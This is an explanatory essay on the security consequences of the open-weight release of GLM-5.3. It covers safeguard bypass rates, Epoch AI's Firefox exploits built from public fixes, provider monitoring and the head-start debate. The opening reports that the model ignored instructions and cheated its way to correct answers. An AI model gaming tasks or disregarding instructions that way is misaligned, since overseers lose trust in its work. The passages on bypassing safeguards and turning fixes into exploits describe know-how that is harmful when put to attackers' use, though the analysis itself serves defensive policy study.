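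Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes this as cheating. A company that lets the model work unattended on its own network could suffer an accident even if nobody intends harm.

### How easily people can get past its safeguards

Fasano and colleagues also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simple techniques bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with safeguards on. The team concluded that Z.ai's weak safeguards significantly increase the hacking ability available to malicious people, though defenders can benefit from the same skills.

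Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells hosted models that compete with Z.ai's cheaper ones. It has also accused Z.ai of copying Claude. CAISI, Irregular and Japan's institute also found strong hacking skills, so the finding about capability does not depend on Anthropic's word. The percentages for safeguards come only from Anthropic. The comparison also favours hosted models, whose filters can stop a request even when the model would comply.

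In August, Z.ai argued on X for publishing the model, saying that an open world needs "an open shield" as well as open attack surfaces. It acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release. Z.ai also has money at stake. KrASIA reports that Z.ai's shares rose by more than 2,000% between its January listing and late June, while GLM-5.2 was attracting attention.

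The bypass rate matters less for anyone using a modified copy. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu* (2026) reports that uncensored versions were circulating by the end of September. (The article is an AI-written summary of a report by The Decoder, and no person checks Le Fil IA's articles before publication.) Early in September, the model's Hugging Face page listed 37 compressed versions and 410,074 downloads in a month, though many were probably automated.

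### Six versions of Firefox

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an October experiment by Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 compromised all six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack was a web page. When a Firefox user opened it, the page read a file from their computer and sent it to the attacker, without the user clicking on anything.

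The attacks exploited the "patch gap", the period between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' computers. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a fix as soon as the developers add it to the public code, and work out which flaw it repairs. Attackers could do this before, but it took considerable expertise and time. GLM-5.3 did it in 12 to 48 hours.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Firefox now ships an update every week, so building a new exploit for each update would cost an attacker about $52,000 a year. If an exploit took two days to build, the attacker would have about five days to use it before the next update. However, Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox research, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. A newcomer would have to pay some of those costs before the first attack, unless somebody else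 had published the necessary tools.

For the most recent versions of Firefox, reading the fixes was not enough. The model also had to use a second, undisclosed flaw to get around the browser's other protections. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it on 27 October. The fix should make similar attacks harder.

Epoch AI spent around $100,000 trying to break Chrome, without success. Ament and colleagues warn that better prompts or a more capable open-weight model might succeed. By contrast, according to Le Fil IA, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 Flash, the smaller model, had built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40.

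Both results could be correct, because an attack on a known flaw in an older version of Chrome, or on one component with other protections switched off, would be much easier than taking over an up-to-date browser. Epoch AI's result is the better guide to the danger for people who install updates promptly, though the cheap attack may be more relevant to those who don't.

#### Safeguards at the companies that host the model

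Epoch AI ran GLM-5.3 through hosted services, including Z.ai's own, and no provider's safeguards intervened. The team presented the work as a security exercise, but its actions were otherwise the same as a real attacker's. GLM-5.2 had been just as compliant in CAISI's tests when testers stated no malicious purpose.

The safeguards failed in this experiment, but not because the weights were published. Z.ai could have monitored its own service for activity such as two days of continuous work on breaking a browser, just as Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts. A filter might still have had trouble telling Epoch AI's researchers from criminals, but a provider could have asked the researchers to identify themselves.

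Hosted services matter for GLM-5.3 because few people can run it at home. The model has 753 billion parameters and takes up about 377 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits per weight, around six times as much as gpt-oss-120b. A casual misuser would find it much easier to pay a hosting company, which could choose to check its customers. Z.ai's licence requires a review only from hosts with more than $10 billion in revenue, and these hosts probably need the least encouragement to take security seriously.

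### What defenders gained

The clearest example of open weights helping a victim is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls that overstated.

Papadatos has a point, because investigating a break-in is different from preventing one. A record of one attack helps defenders recognise the same methods elsewhere, but it doesn't fix the flaws that other attackers use. Hugging Face needed a model that would read attack records without refusing, and the weaker model, GLM-5.2, was good enough. This is a strong argument for giving defenders some capable open-weight model, but a weaker one for publishing a model with more than twice GLM-5.2's ability to build exploits.

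Most of the other documented gains came from controlled access. Glasswing's defenders found their 10,000 vulnerabilities while Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public. Z.ai's 2,436 vulnerabilities were already on record when it published GLM-5.3's weights. These included flaws in Android, Windows and macOS, and Axios lists others in the Linux kernel and widely used Apache and VMware projects. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, which doesn't require sharing the weights.

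These totals probably understate what open weights contribute. A small company that uses GLM-5.3 to find a flaw in its own software has no reason to announce it, whereas Anthropic and Z.ai both have reason to publicise large numbers. In controlled programmes, someone also has to choose the participants. In July, when the defenders in Anthropic's programme had been using Mythos Preview for three months, a major AI company under attack could not get help from the American models it tried.

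### The disclosures of October 2026

In the second half of October, companies and researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that some people called the month "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) mentions PHP2Shell and GitLab among the disclosures. Incident responders were under strain, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance suffered a major security incident at the end of the month. These events came about two months after the release of GLM-5.3, so it is natural to suspect a connection.

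It is not established that open-weight models played any part in the disclosures. A disclosure means that somebody found a flaw and made it known, which is what defenders are supposed to do. Project Glasswing and Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme, were designed to produce disclosures. One would therefore expect a large rise in known flaws if defenders were using AI well, even if attackers had no access to it.

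The rise can still cause harm, because each disclosure leads to a fix and GLM-5.3 can turn fixes into attacks within two days. If defenders publish fixes faster than users can install them, hosted models that help defenders may also create more opportunities for attackers with open-weight models. Chmura predicted in April that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase over the following months. Epoch AI's experiment shows that the means for such attacks now exist, but it did not measure how often criminals use them.

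Counts of actual attacks would be better evidence. Lambert notes that reported hacks have increased but treats the Binance case with caution, because cryptocurrency companies suffered large thefts long before models could hack. Axios reported in August that researchers at Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. That attack happened before GLM-5.3's weights were released. An open-source agent may also run on a hosted model, since the agent is only the software that lets a model use tools.

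Investigators will often be unable to tell which model an attacker used. A company that hosts a model can search its records for an exploit, but someone running GLM-5.3 on rented processors leaves no such record with Z.ai. Evidence would have to come from a seized computer, a careless message or files that the attacker left behind. The lack of proof that an attack involved an open-weight model is therefore only weak evidence that it did not.

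### Lambert's prediction

A few weeks before the disclosures, Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, had argued that fears about open-weight models were exaggerated. He thought GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview, but more than a month after its release, he saw little public sign that much had changed. He also suggested that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos Preview had become public in April. He thought attacks would have increased faster than they already were, but without a sudden jump.

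Lambert was responding to strong warnings. In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anthropic had written that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security.

On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he still largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software, and that he should have given more credit to people who had discussed the danger reasonably. He also wrote that technology companies working extra hard to repair their products is a very different outcome from public infrastructure failing, and that so far the disruption had mostly affected companies that run large digital services.

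He is right that an exploit is only one part of an attack. Someone using Epoch AI's method would still have to get Firefox users to visit the malicious page, pick out valuable files and make money from them without getting caught. These steps slow attackers down and give defenders more chances to stop them. But they also mean harm from a new model would take time to appear.

Suppose criminals start using a model on the day of its release, and investigators take six months on average to discover an attack and trace it to the model. If the chance of discovery stays constant, only about 28% of first-day attacks would be public after two months (1 − e^(−2/6) ≈ 0.28), and the share would be smaller for later attacks. Two months without public reports of attacks would therefore be mildly reassuring about a sudden catastrophe, but only weak evidence against a gradual rise in crime.

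Some security specialists fear a gradual rise in harm most. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task holds most cybercriminals back, so a private agent that helps with many tasks could transform their business. On this view, GLM-5.2 was already dangerous enough in June. Lambert's test, whether open models would cripple infrastructure in an unprecedented way, would miss that kind of harm.

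The calm after GLM-5.3's release is also poor evidence of what an openly released Mythos Preview would have done in April, because it could mean either that the danger was always small or that defenders' head start worked. By the end of August, defenders had spent 143 days using Mythos Preview to find flaws. If they repaired many of the most dangerous ones, GLM-5.3 would have caused less damage than Mythos Preview would have in April.

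### What about five months bought

The head start may have been somewhat longer than 143 days. GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests, but six to seven months behind the best hosted models on Epoch AI's broader index, which would mean it had not quite caught up. In November, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Anthropic's later Mythos 5. Mythos Preview's lead over open-weight models was therefore between about five and eight months, in line with UK AISI's earlier estimates for other models.

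Anthropic's decision created at most part of that time. The company does not publish its models' weights, so without the restriction it would realistically have sold access to Mythos Preview in April, with filters and monitoring. Z.ai might then have taken just as long to release GLM-5.3. The restriction mainly kept the model from criminals who could have evaded the filters, as the espionage group did with Claude Code in 2025. It may also have prevented the kind of copying that happened to Anthropic's public models.

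The months helped defenders most with flaws that already existed. Each one that a Glasswing participant found and repaired before 28 August was one fewer for GLM-5.3 to find. But developers keep writing new code and publishing new fixes. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox relied on repairs that Mozilla had only just made, so searching for flaws in May could not have prevented them. Closing the patch gap requires developers to change how they work, for example by keeping fixes private until they are ready to deliver them, or by delivering them faster. A head start gives developers time to make such changes, but six successful attacks in September and October show that the changes at Firefox had not gone far enough.

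A researcher could measure the benefit fairly directly by having GLM-5.3 search the April versions of important programs for exploitable flaws, then checking how many of those flaws developers had fixed by the day its weights came out. If it found 100 and developers had fixed 60, the head start could have eliminated up to 60% of them. The researcher would have to subtract the fixes that would have happened anyway, perhaps estimating them from fixes to the same programs over an earlier five months. The result would be more informative than the count of 10,000 vulnerabilities because it would include only flaws that an attacker with GLM-5.3 could have used.

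Lawfare argues that delay is a distraction and that governments should prepare for everyone having a model like Mythos 5 on their desk, because keeping such models from bad actors is an "unwinnable battle". Permanent control is probably unachievable, given that an open-weight equivalent arrived within months. But preparation takes time, and a hospital that has to replace old equipment will be safer with eight months to do it than with three. The stronger objection to restriction is that most hospitals and volunteer programmers never had Mythos Preview, so they benefited only if a selected defender repaired the software they used and they then installed the update.

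Z.ai could have extended defenders' head start by keeping GLM-5.3's weights private for longer than the two weeks it chose. Acting alone, it could have given defenders two to three more months, somewhat more than half the time they had already had, because Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro would have ended the head start in November anyway. A longer extension would have required Moonshot to hold back its weights as well.
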